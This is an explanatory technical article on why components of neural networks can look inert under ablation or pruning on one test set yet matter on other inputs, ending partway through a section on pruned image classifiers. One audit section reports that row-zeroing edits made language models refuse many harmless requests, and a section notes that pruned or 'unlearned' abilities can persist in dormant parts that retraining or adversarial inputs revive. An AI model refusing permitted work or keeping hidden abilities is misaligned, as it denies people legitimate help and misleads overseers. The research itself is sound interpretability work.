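# Model components that look inert on a test set but matter elsewhere

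## What it means for a part of a network to look inert

A component of a neural network looks inert when removing it doesn't change the network's test results. Engineers use this observation to shrink models, and researchers use it to work out which parts of a model do what. People also go further and conclude that the part does nothing, that the model is safer without it, or that the model has lost some unwanted skill. Whether those conclusions hold depends on what the part does in situations the test left out.

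### The parts of a network and the operations on them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The multipliers are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A neuron, or unit, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and have attention heads as well as neurons. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from other tokens. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) describes this arrangement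 in detail. In a mixture-of-experts layer, many parallel sub-networks called experts replace a single block of neurons, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. "Component" here means any removable part: a weight, neuron, head, layer or expert, or a learned feature (a pattern of internal activity that researchers treat as one unit).

The loss measures how wrong an output is. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised data set. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with a fixed or sampled value, to see what changes. Pruning removes components permanently. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to delete the parts with the lowest importance scores, retrain the network to recover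 its accuracy, and repeat. It notes that such methods can remove 89% of the weights from ResNet56, an image classifier, which is one reason many people believe large networks contain many parts they don't need. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or abilities.

### Importance on a distribution

The standard measure of importance is old. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Write $D$ for a data distribution (a source of inputs, each with its own frequency), $L$ for the loss, $f$ for the network and $f_{-c}$ for the network without component $c$. Then

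$$I_D(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(f_{-c}, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(f, x)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs from $D$. The component is inert on $D$ if $I_D(c) \le \delta$, for a margin $\delta$ that the tester fixes beforehand. In practice the tester estimates $I_D(c)$ from a finite sample, which adds an error of its own.

Because $I_D(c)$ is an average, a component can matter a lot on a few inputs and still count as inert. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with four on/off inputs to output "on" when the first two were both on and, as an exception, when all four were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. Over 100 training runs, their estimate of relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Trimming the least relevant unit first would therefore remove the exception unit and leave a network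 that is right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. If the all-off input is rare in $D$, or $\delta$ is large, the exception unit counts as inert.

Image classifiers behave in much the same way. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that zeroing a single unit tends not to reduce overall accuracy much but significantly reduces accuracy on some classes. Such a unit may be inert on the whole validation set but important on a distribution containing only one of those classes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) narrows $D$ to a single input, where a part is unimportant to the extent that ablating it, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Averaging over many inputs loses this detail. For example, if removing a component raises the loss by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, $I_D(c)$ is zero.

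The definition also counts a component as inert when removing it helps. Michel and colleagues masked the heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 heads in its encoder self-attention (the part that processes the source sentence) changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount when masked, and in 4 of those 8 cases the score rose.

What a person judging an inertness claim would like to know is how often a verdict reached on $D$ fails on some other distribution $D'$:

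$$S(D, D') = \frac{\text{number of components with } I_D(c) \le \delta \text{ and } I_{D'}(c) > \delta}{\text{number of components with } I_D(c) \le \delta}.$$

A value of 0 means that everything inert on $D$ is also inert on $D'$, and a value of 1 means that none of it is.

Yeast genetics offers a rough estimate of a similar share. Deleting any one of about 80% of yeast genes has no obvious effect on cells in a rich growth medium. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) reports 1,144 assays of deletion strains under chemical or environmental stress, and 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. If only 3% of all genes showed no effect in any condition, then at least 77 of every 80 genes that looked inert in the rich medium, or about 96%, mattered in some other condition. This is a lenient version of $S$, since each gene had over a thousand chances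 to show an effect. There is also little reason to expect the same number in neural networks, because natural selection tends to remove genes that never help, and training need not do the same to weights.

For neural networks, the evidence often comes as a correlation instead. Michel and colleagues repeated their head-by-head test on out-of-domain data and found a correlation above 0.5 between a head's effects on the two data sets. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a weaker link in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using training data that fitted two rules: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or proper nesting. They then ablated the attention patterns by making every head weight all earlier tokens equally. Accuracy on data like the training data fell by only 0.6% on average. On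 strings where the two rules disagree, the same ablation substantially lowered accuracy in some models and raised it in others. The correlation between the effects on the two kinds of data was 0.24. Neither correlation gives $S$, because Michel and colleagues pooled heads that mattered on the original test set with heads that looked inert there, and Li and colleagues compared whole models with all heads ablated at once.

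### Four reasons for looking inert

Some components are useless, meaning that removing them doesn't change the output on any input. For simple networks, one can prove this from the weights, without any test data. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023), which builds on a 1992 result by Sussmann, lists the cases for a network with one hidden layer. A unit whose outgoing weight is zero can be removed. A unit whose incoming weight is zero produces a constant, which one can add to a fixed term elsewhere, and two units with identical incoming weights can be merged. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same idea to deeper networks, deleting units whose output is constant over the range of permitted inputs and adjusting the rest of the network to compensate.

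Other components look inert only because the inputs in $D$ don't use them. For example, if the router sends no tokens from $D$ to an expert, then $I_D$ for that expert is exactly zero, whatever the expert would do with other text.

A component may also look inert because another compensates when it is removed. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this as an OR gate, in which the downstream unit works as long as at least one of its inputs arrives. In GPT-2 Small, they found that cutting one connection into such a gate had little effect on the output, and that the connections into a gate almost always came from heads with the same function. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated an entire attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language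 Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect compensation for many heads in later layers of several models.

Because parts can cover for each other in this way, tests that remove one part at a time are a poor guide to removing many at once. Few of the translation model's heads mattered singly, but Michel and colleagues could prune only about 20% of them together before the score dropped noticeably. In BERT, a language model, they could prune about 40%. Yeast cells show the same pattern. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* (Yeung, Sahin and Andrews, 2022) reports that about 1,000 yeast genes are essential on their own, while some 550,000 pairs of mutations do more harm together than their separate effects would predict.

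Finally, a component may look inert because another component cancels its effect. Suppose a neuron pushes the output up, and a later neuron receives its signal and pushes the output down by the same amount. Ablating the first neuron removes both pushes, so the output doesn't change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports partial cancellation in four language models judging whether statements were true. One or two neurons per model carried just over half of the verdict. These core neurons could influence 81 downstream directions (neurons and similar units), of which 52 were "counterweights" that pushed against the core in proportion to its signal. Ablating a core neuron also reduces the counterweights' push, so the damage is smaller than the neuron's contribution.

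Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general comes from releasing this existing opposition between components, not from a backup switching on. The earlier *Copy Suppression* (2023) supports part of this claim. It attributes 39% of the self-repair in one GPT-2 Small task to two heads that work against the others. But the new experiments mainly cover one true/false task, read at a single token, and redundant parallel paths like those in the OR gates are a different arrangement. Backup and cancellation probably both occur, and a single ablation does not distinguish them.

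### A toy network with all four

Consider a network that sets the level of an alarm. Its inputs are smoke $s$ (0 or 1), gas $g$ (0 or 1) and heat $t$ (zero or more). The correct level is $s + g + \max(0, t-1)$, so heat counts only above 1. The network has five first-layer units,

$$h_1 = s,\quad h_2 = g,\quad h_3 = s,\quad h_4 = s,\quad h_5 = t,$$

two second-layer units, $k_1 = \min(1, h_3 + h_4)$ and $k_2 = \min(1, h_5)$, and the output

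$$\hat{y} = 0 \cdot h_1 + h_2 + k_1 + h_5 - k_2.$$

This network is right on every possible input. The test distribution $D$ has four equally frequent cases: nothing, smoke, heat of 1, and smoke with heat of 1. The other distribution $D'$ also has four: nothing, smoke, gas, and heat of 3. The loss is the squared error, and $\delta = 0.1$.

| Unit removed | Why it looks inert | $I_D$ | $I_{D'}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
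| $h_1$ | useless: outgoing weight is zero | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | unused: no gas in $D$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| $h_3$ | $h_4$ covers for it | 0 | 0 |
| $h_4$ | $h_3$ covers for it | 0 | 0 |
| $h_5$ | $k_2$ cancels it when $t \le 1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $k_1$ | not inert | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $k_2$ | not inert | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Five units score exactly zero on $D$. More samples from $D$ would not change these scores, since removing any one of the five leaves every output on $D$ unchanged. Two of the five, $h_2$ and $h_5$, matter on $D'$, so $S(D, D') = 0.4$. Removing all five together raises the loss on $D$ to 0.5, because $h_3$ and $h_4$ are each redundant only while the other is present.

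### Three changes that can expose a component

Shifted inputs expose $h_2$ and $h_5$ in the toy network, but real networks are less tidy, and how much is revealed depends on the shift. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablating blocks of an image model with control disturbances of the same size. Under Gaussian noise, ablating certain early blocks reduced accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points more than the control did. Under JPEG compression and defocus blur, the control did more harm than ablation for most of the blocks with a significant difference. A component that looks inert on one kind of corrupted image may therefore matter on another.

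A unit that matters on no input can start to matter when the network's weights change. Suppose someone fine-tunes the toy network's output weights on one example, smoke alone, with a new target of 2. The units $h_1$ and $k_1$ are equally active on that example, so gradient descent (the usual training method) moves their outgoing weights by equal amounts, from 0 to 0.5 and from 1 to 1.5. Removing $h_1$ now raises the loss on that example by 0.25. Similarly, if fine-tuning happened to set the incoming weight of $h_4$ to zero, $h_3$ would be the only route for smoke, and $I_D(h_3)$ would rise to 0.5.

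An adversary searches for the input that does the most damage, so the relevant figure is a maximum instead of an average:

$$\max_{x \in X}\,[L(f_{-c}, x) - L(f, x)],$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs the adversary can supply. With $h_5$ gone and heat of up to 10 allowed, the adversary picks $t = 10$. The correct level is 9, the pruned network's output is $0$, and the squared error is 81, against an average of 1 on $D'$. An adversary can also aim at an intact network and look for inputs that wake a dormant component, one that is present in the weights but has no visible effect on ordinary inputs.

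### The claims that depend on the answer

The weakest claim is that a part can be removed. If the model will only receive inputs from $D$ and its weights will not change, a small $I_D(c)$ is enough to justify removing that one part, whichever of the four reasons explains it. Broader claims need more evidence. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) found in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that on difficult tasks, later fine-tuning did not restore the performance lost to pruning, even when the deleted weights were the smallest and seemingly least consequential.

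A claim that pruning made a model safer is about rare behaviour, which ordinary test data seldom trigger. A part that produces harmful answers to unusual requests may look inert on everyday text, and so may a part that produces refusals. Pruning the parts that matter least on everyday text could delete either one. Even if it deletes a part that produced harmful answers, a backup part that can produce them may remain.

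Unlearning needs the strongest evidence, because one has to show that nothing left in the model can bring the ability back. *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024) identifies the neurons most relevant to the class of images to be forgotten, on the premise that specific neurons store the key information about a class. If the relevance score misses a neuron that also carries this information, the information survives. Suppose that someone wants the alarm in the toy network to forget smoke and sets the outgoing weight of $k_1$ to zero. The alarm's output no longer depends on smoke for any input, so no test of its outputs, even an adversarial one, can detect the information that remains. But $h_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ still respond to smoke exactly as before, and retraining the outgoing weight of either $h_1$ or $k_1$ fully restores the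 ability.

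## Scoring parts by removing them

To compute the importance score $I_D(c)$, a tester switches component $c$ off and measures the loss again. Later layers still read from the place where $c$ wrote its output, so the tester has to put a replacement value there. The choice of value can change how important the component appears.

### What to put in the gap

Write $a_c(x)$ for the output of $c$ on input $x$. Three fillers are common:

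- zero ablation: $a_c(x)$ becomes $0$;
- mean ablation: $a_c(x)$ becomes $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[a_c(z)]$, the component's average output on a reference set;
- resample ablation: $a_c(x)$ becomes $a_c(x')$, its output on another input $x'$ drawn at random.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these with a fourth, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the loss lowest.

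Zero ablation is closest to pruning, because a deleted component contributes nothing. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. A head that adds 100 to a later sum on every input carries no information about the input, yet zeroing it could do great damage. Mean ablation would replace 100 with 100 and change nothing. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used mean ablation for this reason when testing the first-layer heads of a small transformer. The mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the study concluded that the heads' outputs barely depend on their inputs. That would not justify deleting the heads outright, because their average output might have to be added back as a constant.

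Mean ablation therefore makes a part look inert if its output is constant on $D$, even if it would vary elsewhere. Resample ablation works poorly for rare events. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Replacing its output with its output on a random donor input changes the value in only about 2% of runs ($2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$), and in the other 98% the value stays the same.

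Ahmad and colleagues worked out how far each filler pushes a neuron. Their prompts come in pairs, a true statement and a false one that differ in a single fact. For a prompt $x$ with partner $x'$, let $m$ be the midpoint of the neuron's two outputs and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to $v$ is then a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 erases the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement in the pair. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Zeroing it is a dose of −5 on the true statement, which pushes it far past its value on the false one. On the false statement the dose is +5, which makes the original signal five times stronger. The two doses average to 0, so the average effect over the pair may look sensible even though neither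 run removed the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but it also overshoots on pairs where $\Delta$ is small.

### Scores that skip the removal

Ablating billions of weights one at a time would take billions of test runs, so pruning methods use cheaper scores. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$, and let $X_j$ list the values of that input over the calibration data (the sample on which the method computes its scores). Three common scores are

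$$\underbrace{|w_{ij}|}_{\text{magnitude}}, \qquad \underbrace{|w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2}_{\text{Wanda}}, \qquad \underbrace{\left| w_{ij} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} \right|}_{\text{SNIP}}.$$

Here $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares, and the Wanda formula is the one that Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) give in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. The SNIP score approximates an ablation. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by

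$$L(0) - L(w) = -w\,L'(w) + \tfrac{1}{2} w^2 L''(w) - \dots,$$

and SNIP keeps only the size of the first term. Dropping the sign hides whether a weight helps or hurts, which matters when someone wants to compare its effects on harmful and harmless prompts.

Magnitude scores don't take the data into account, and they depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Multiplying the input sum of a ReLU unit (one that passes on positive sums and outputs zero otherwise) by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, but those weights' magnitude scores fall a hundredfold. Wanda corrects for this, because the unit's activity rises by the same factor. But Wanda doesn't account for anything downstream of unit $i$, so a weak signal gets a low score even if a later layer multiplies it by 1,000.

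Wanda also averages over calibration samples. An input that equals 1 on one sample in 10,000, and 0 otherwise, has a root-mean-square value of 0.01. A weight of 1 on that input therefore gets the same score as a weight of 0.01 on an input that always equals 1.

SNIP ignores curvature, which is a serious gap in a trained network. If the loss is $(w-2)^2$, training ends at $w = 2$, where the gradient is zero. The score is then zero, although deleting the weight would raise the loss by 4. SNIP was originally used on untrained networks, where this problem is much smaller.

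The alarm network from the previous section shows how the scores differ. The last three columns give the score of each weight leaving the unit, computed on $D$.

| Unit | $I_D$ (zero ablation) | $I_{D'}$ | Magnitude | Wanda | SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| $h_4$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| $h_5$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
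| $k_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The network makes no errors, so every gradient is zero and SNIP gives every weight a score of zero. Wanda misses $h_2$, the gas unit, because $D$ contains no gas. It gives a high score to $h_5$, which appeared inert under ablation on $D$, because $h_5$ is active on $D$ and only its effect on the output cancels. A score that takes little compute can therefore catch a part that ablation misses, though Wanda does so here because its score doesn't depend on the output.

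### Parts that cover for each other

The best-known example of backup components comes from a circuit in GPT-2 Small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues mapped in 2022. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The task is to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help the model produce "Mary". Researchers measure success by the margin, the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

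In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers, but the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss by increasing their direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers prevented this compensation by holding the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

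McGrath and colleagues saw this kind of self-repair even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it would be an obvious reason for backups to develop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary text instead of a template. *Copy Suppression* separated two mechanisms in the names task. After the name movers are removed, backup heads attend more to the name and raise its score, while "negative" heads attend less to it and stop lowering its score.

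Whether backups really switch on is in dispute. To test their view that they don't, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on a core neuron in steps and measured how much each later neuron $r$ contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed a rough straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

and lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses left out of the fit, depending on the model. A part that stayed at rest until the signal had gone would produce a bend. In the names circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, all with a negative slope.

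This dispute matters less for judging inertness than it might seem. For example, a neuron with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes nothing in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and 0.5 when the core signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$). Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, and Gong and colleagues would call it a dormant backup. Either way, ablating it in the intact model shows no effect.

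Several backups can also hide each other. Suppose part $A$ has two backups, $B$ and $C$, and all three carry the same signal, which is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The correct output is the signal, and the loss is the squared error. In one design, either backup can replace $A$ alone, so the output is $\max(A, B, C)$. In another, each backup supplies half of the signal, so the output is $\max(A, \tfrac{1}{2}(B + C))$. The table gives the rise in loss after each removal.

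| Parts removed | Either backup suffices | Backups share the job |
|---|---|---|
| any one part | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ and one backup | 0 | 0.125 |
| all three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three parts look inert in both designs when they are removed one at a time. Removing pairs exposes the shared design, but if either backup suffices, the effect appears only when all three parts are removed. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude more generally in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if the effect of removing $A$ depends on whether $B$ is present, importance isn't a property of $A$ alone.

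Gong and colleagues avoid the full search by fixing a set $S$ of components, removing it, and ranking every other component by how much its ablation effect grows:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. They also prove that some step of this kind is necessary. In some networks a dormant backup and a useless part have the same activity, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect, so no score built from those quantities can separate them.

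In the names task, the ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation and 50% for guessing. This probability is called the area under the curve (AUC). On a wider set of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs the right $S$. In the design where either backup suffices, setting $S = \{A\}$ gives $B$ and $C$ a growth of zero, so the analyst has to remove both $A$ and $B$ to detect $C$.

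### Damage from the removal itself

The opposite error is to blame a component for damage that the intervention caused. Ablation may put the network in a state that no real input produces, and later layers may then fail because their inputs are unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components in a transformer add their outputs to one running sum, so zeroing an irrelevant component can push the inputs of relevant ones outside their normal range. In its experiments, zero ablation was too aggressive, and the final model needed more components to maintain performance.

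*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far three other common interventions move a network's internal states from natural ones. Each moved them further than two samples of natural states lie from each other, even a method that changes activity along a single average direction. An intervention may also activate a pathway that the intact network doesn't use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which replacing part of a layer's activity changed the output through a dormant parallel pathway. It also cites a reply that disputes how often this happens.

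A natural filler reduces the problem, but a control is better. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets identified the backups no better than chance (an AUC of 0.40), so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. The MambaVision study of image models similarly used size-matched disturbances as controls.

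Transformers normalise the running sum at each layer, so deleting one component changes the scale of everything else. As another control, Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the original scaling factors held fixed. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the AUC rose to 0.98. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Both results suggest that self-repair is mostly not an artefact of normalisation, at least on these two tasks.

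Researchers can also retrain the network after each removal, which lets the remaining parts adapt. But this tests whether a network could learn to work without the component, which may be possible even when the original network relies on it heavily.

### An audit of seven scores

Eswar and colleagues tested seven scores for the importance of rows in a model's weight matrices. A row contains all the weights that produce one output number of a layer. For each score, they ranked every row in the model, zeroed the 30% with the lowest scores and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. In a separate run, they zeroed the 30% with the highest scores. They did no retraining. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token, so lower is better. If a score is good, perplexity should rise little when the low-scoring rows are zeroed and severely when the high-scoring rows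 are.

The four simple scores were random numbers, magnitude, Wanda summed over the row, and average activation. The other three were attribution methods, which trace a prediction back through the network to the parts that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the credit layer by layer, integrated gradients (IG) averages gradients along a path from a zero baseline, and a consensus score averages the ranks from both. Each data-based score used 128 short text samples. The table gives perplexity after zeroing the lowest-scoring 30% of rows.

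| Score | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing removed | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| random | 548,000 | 102,000 | 762,000 | 7.2 million | 3.2 billion |
| magnitude | 364,000 | 48,000 | 1.05 million | 7.4 million | 317,000 |
| Wanda (row sum) | 359,000 | 347,000 | 360,000 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| average activation | 94,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 188 million |
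| LRP | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| IG | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| consensus | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |

The three attribution methods separated more important rows from less important ones. Zeroing the rows they ranked highest sent perplexity above 120,000 in every model. The simple scores failed this test, and Wanda's order was backwards in two models. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing the rows Wanda ranked as important gave a perplexity of 93,000, against 347,000 for those it ranked as unimportant. Random selection showed no consistent difference between the two runs, which indicates that zeroing rows doesn't by itself create the pattern.

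Passing this test doesn't mean the low-scoring rows were inert. Even the best result for Llama 3.1 8B had six times the original perplexity, and average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 0.67 to 0.39 (a wrecked model scores about 0.3). The rows that LRP and IG both placed in their lowest 30% came much closer to being inert. Zeroing this set, which is smaller because the two lists only partly overlap, raised perplexity from 10.6 to 10.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.6 to 20.9 in Qwen3.

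A layer-matched control tests whether a score has found the right rows or only the right layers, by zeroing the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. For IG in Llama 3.1 8B, the control's perplexity was 1,301 against 98 for the real selection, so IG's choice of rows mattered. LRP did worse than its control in both Llama (830 against 459) and Qwen3 (724 against 649). Eswar and colleagues compare these controls only with the consensus score, but based on these results, LRP's success in the low-score run seems to have come from its choice of layers, not rows.

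How well Wanda performs also depends on how many rows one removes. In Gemma 3, zeroing the 10% of rows that Wanda ranked lowest left both perplexity and task accuracy unchanged, while the attribution methods raised perplexity to between 36 and 57. Zeroing 15% by Wanda's ranking raised perplexity to 15,000. The published method scores individual weights and had to be adapted to whole rows for the audit, so this result is weak evidence about Wanda as people normally use it.

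A ranking can be perfectly repeatable and still put vital rows at the bottom, although some testers take stability as a sign that a score is reliable. Wanda's ranking was the most stable of any score that used data, with a correlation of 0.9998 between its ranking on 8 text samples and its ranking on 128.

In a second part of the audit, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that carry a specific behaviour. They scored each row by how strongly it promoted compliance with harmful requests compared with matched harmless ones, then zeroed the top-scoring rows to make the model refuse. When they used LRP to choose rows in Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 81% of hateful requests, compared with 27% for the layer-matched control. For medical requests the figures were 77% and 0.3%, but that edit zeroed a tenth of all rows and reduced the model's score on a mathematics test from 51% to zero. The top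 1% of rows according to LRP and IG overlapped by only 3% to 6%, but zeroing either kind of selection produced refusals, so a successful edit doesn't show that the method found all the rows involved.

Eswar and colleagues warn that an edit can look complete on the calibration prompts and still generalise unsafely. In Llama 3.2 1B, the LRP edit for medical requests raised refusals from 9% to 59% on new prompts from the same collection as the calibration prompts. On SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the rate stayed at 20%. That figure is a rough estimate because SorryBench has only about ten questions per category, but an IG edit of Qwen3 had a similar result. Refusals rose from 4% to 66% on the familiar collection and stayed at 40% on SorryBench.

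Other edits made the model refuse too many harmless requests. After the attribution-based edits, Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer than 10% of the collection's own harmless prompts in all but one case. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, its refusal rate rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%.

### An effect that fades when the wording changes

The wording of the test prompts alone can change whether a part appears to matter. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, revisited the names task in GPT-2 Small and trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of learned features. For each of 16 names, Munigety found a feature that responded strongly when that name was the right answer.

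Removing one such feature lowered the margin by 0.67 on average when its name was the right answer and had almost no effect otherwise. Averaged over all prompts, removing the most selective feature lowered the margin only from 3.71 to 3.60, a drop that is easy to overlook. Removing fifteen features at once still left the model correct on 98.4% of prompts. The features with the sharpest responses tended to have the smallest effects (a correlation of −0.56 over ten features), so picking features by how sharply they respond would favour the less important ones.

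Munigety then changed the sentence frame, for instance from "gave a drink to" to "it was John who handed". The model still solved the task, but the average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 with the original wording to 0.42 with the new one. The effect fell only from 0.92 to 0.74 for the "Mary" feature, but from 0.78 to 0.18 for "Adam" and from 0.85 to 0.08 for "Sid". With a margin of $\delta = 0.2$, someone who tested only the new wording would have called the "Adam" and "Sid" features inert.

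The features' activity fell by only 10% to 20%, and their AUC for detecting the name stayed at 1.00 with both wordings. Detection shows that a feature responds to something, but not how much the output depends on that response, which ablation measures. The detection test was also easy because the negative examples never contained the name, so a feature that merely registered the presence of "Sid" would have scored 1.00 too.

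When Munigety tried eight names that the autoencoder had not seen in training, none of the ten features ranked most selective on the original names was the strongest for any of them. Three other features were the strongest instead, and one of these responded most strongly to "Anna", "Mark", "Tim" and "Kate".

These results come from ten features in one small model, and the measured effect with the original wording was 0.67 in one batch and 0.89 in another. The fall to 0.42 is larger than that variation, but not by much. The attention heads were steadier. The strongest name mover alone had restored 102% of the margin lost in a deliberately corrupted run, and it still restored 96% with the new wording. So a finding that holds for a head across wordings may not hold for the features inside the same circuit.

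## Pruned image classifiers on shifted images

Munigety kept the model fixed and changed the wording of its prompts. This kind of test is easier to run on image classifiers because standard sets of altered images already exist. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are their test images with noise, blur, fog, compression and other corruptions added, each at five levels of severity. A tester can prune a classifier as much as possible without lowering its accuracy on clean images, then check whether it still matches the original on the corrupted ones.

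### Why the unpruned network needs the same test

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, some with 90% of their weights pruned, and tested both kinds on clean and corrupted images. The table gives the percentage of images each kind classified correctly, for clean images and three of the corruptions. Corruption also harms unpruned networks, so the last column subtracts the accuracy gap between the two kinds on clean images from the gap on corrupted ones.

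| Test images | Unpruned | 90% pruned | Gap | Gap beyond the clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 76.68 | 72.60 | 4.08 | |
| brightness | 69.49 | 64.12 | 5.37 | 1.29 |
| frosted-glass blur | 40.89 | 36.87 | 4.02 | −0.06 |
| impulse noise | 42.23 | 25.29 | 16.94 | 12.86 |

Impulse noise lowers the pruned network's accuracy by about 47 points and the unpruned network's by over 34, so pruning accounts for about 13 points of the drop. Someone who tested only the pruned network might attribute the whole drop to pruning. Frosted-glass blur harms the unpruned network slightly more than impulse noise does, but pruning doesn't make that drop any worse.

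Liebenwein and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition. Write $\text{Err}_D(\theta)$ for the share of images from $D$ that a network with weights $\theta$ gets wrong. The excess error is the rise in error when the images shift from $D$ to $D'$:

$$e(\theta, D') = \text{Err}_{D'}(\theta) - \text{Err}_{D}(\theta).$$

The last column of the table is the pruned network's excess error minus the unpruned network's. If this difference were zero at every level of pruning, tests on clean images would reliably predict how much pruning increases error on shifted ones.

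Their second measure, prune potential, is the largest share of a network that one can prune while staying within a margin $\delta$ of the original:

$$P(\theta, D) = \max_{c}\; 1 - \frac{\lVert c \rVert_0}{\lVert \theta \rVert_0} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\ell(y, f_{c \odot \hat\theta}(x)) - \ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] \le \delta.$$

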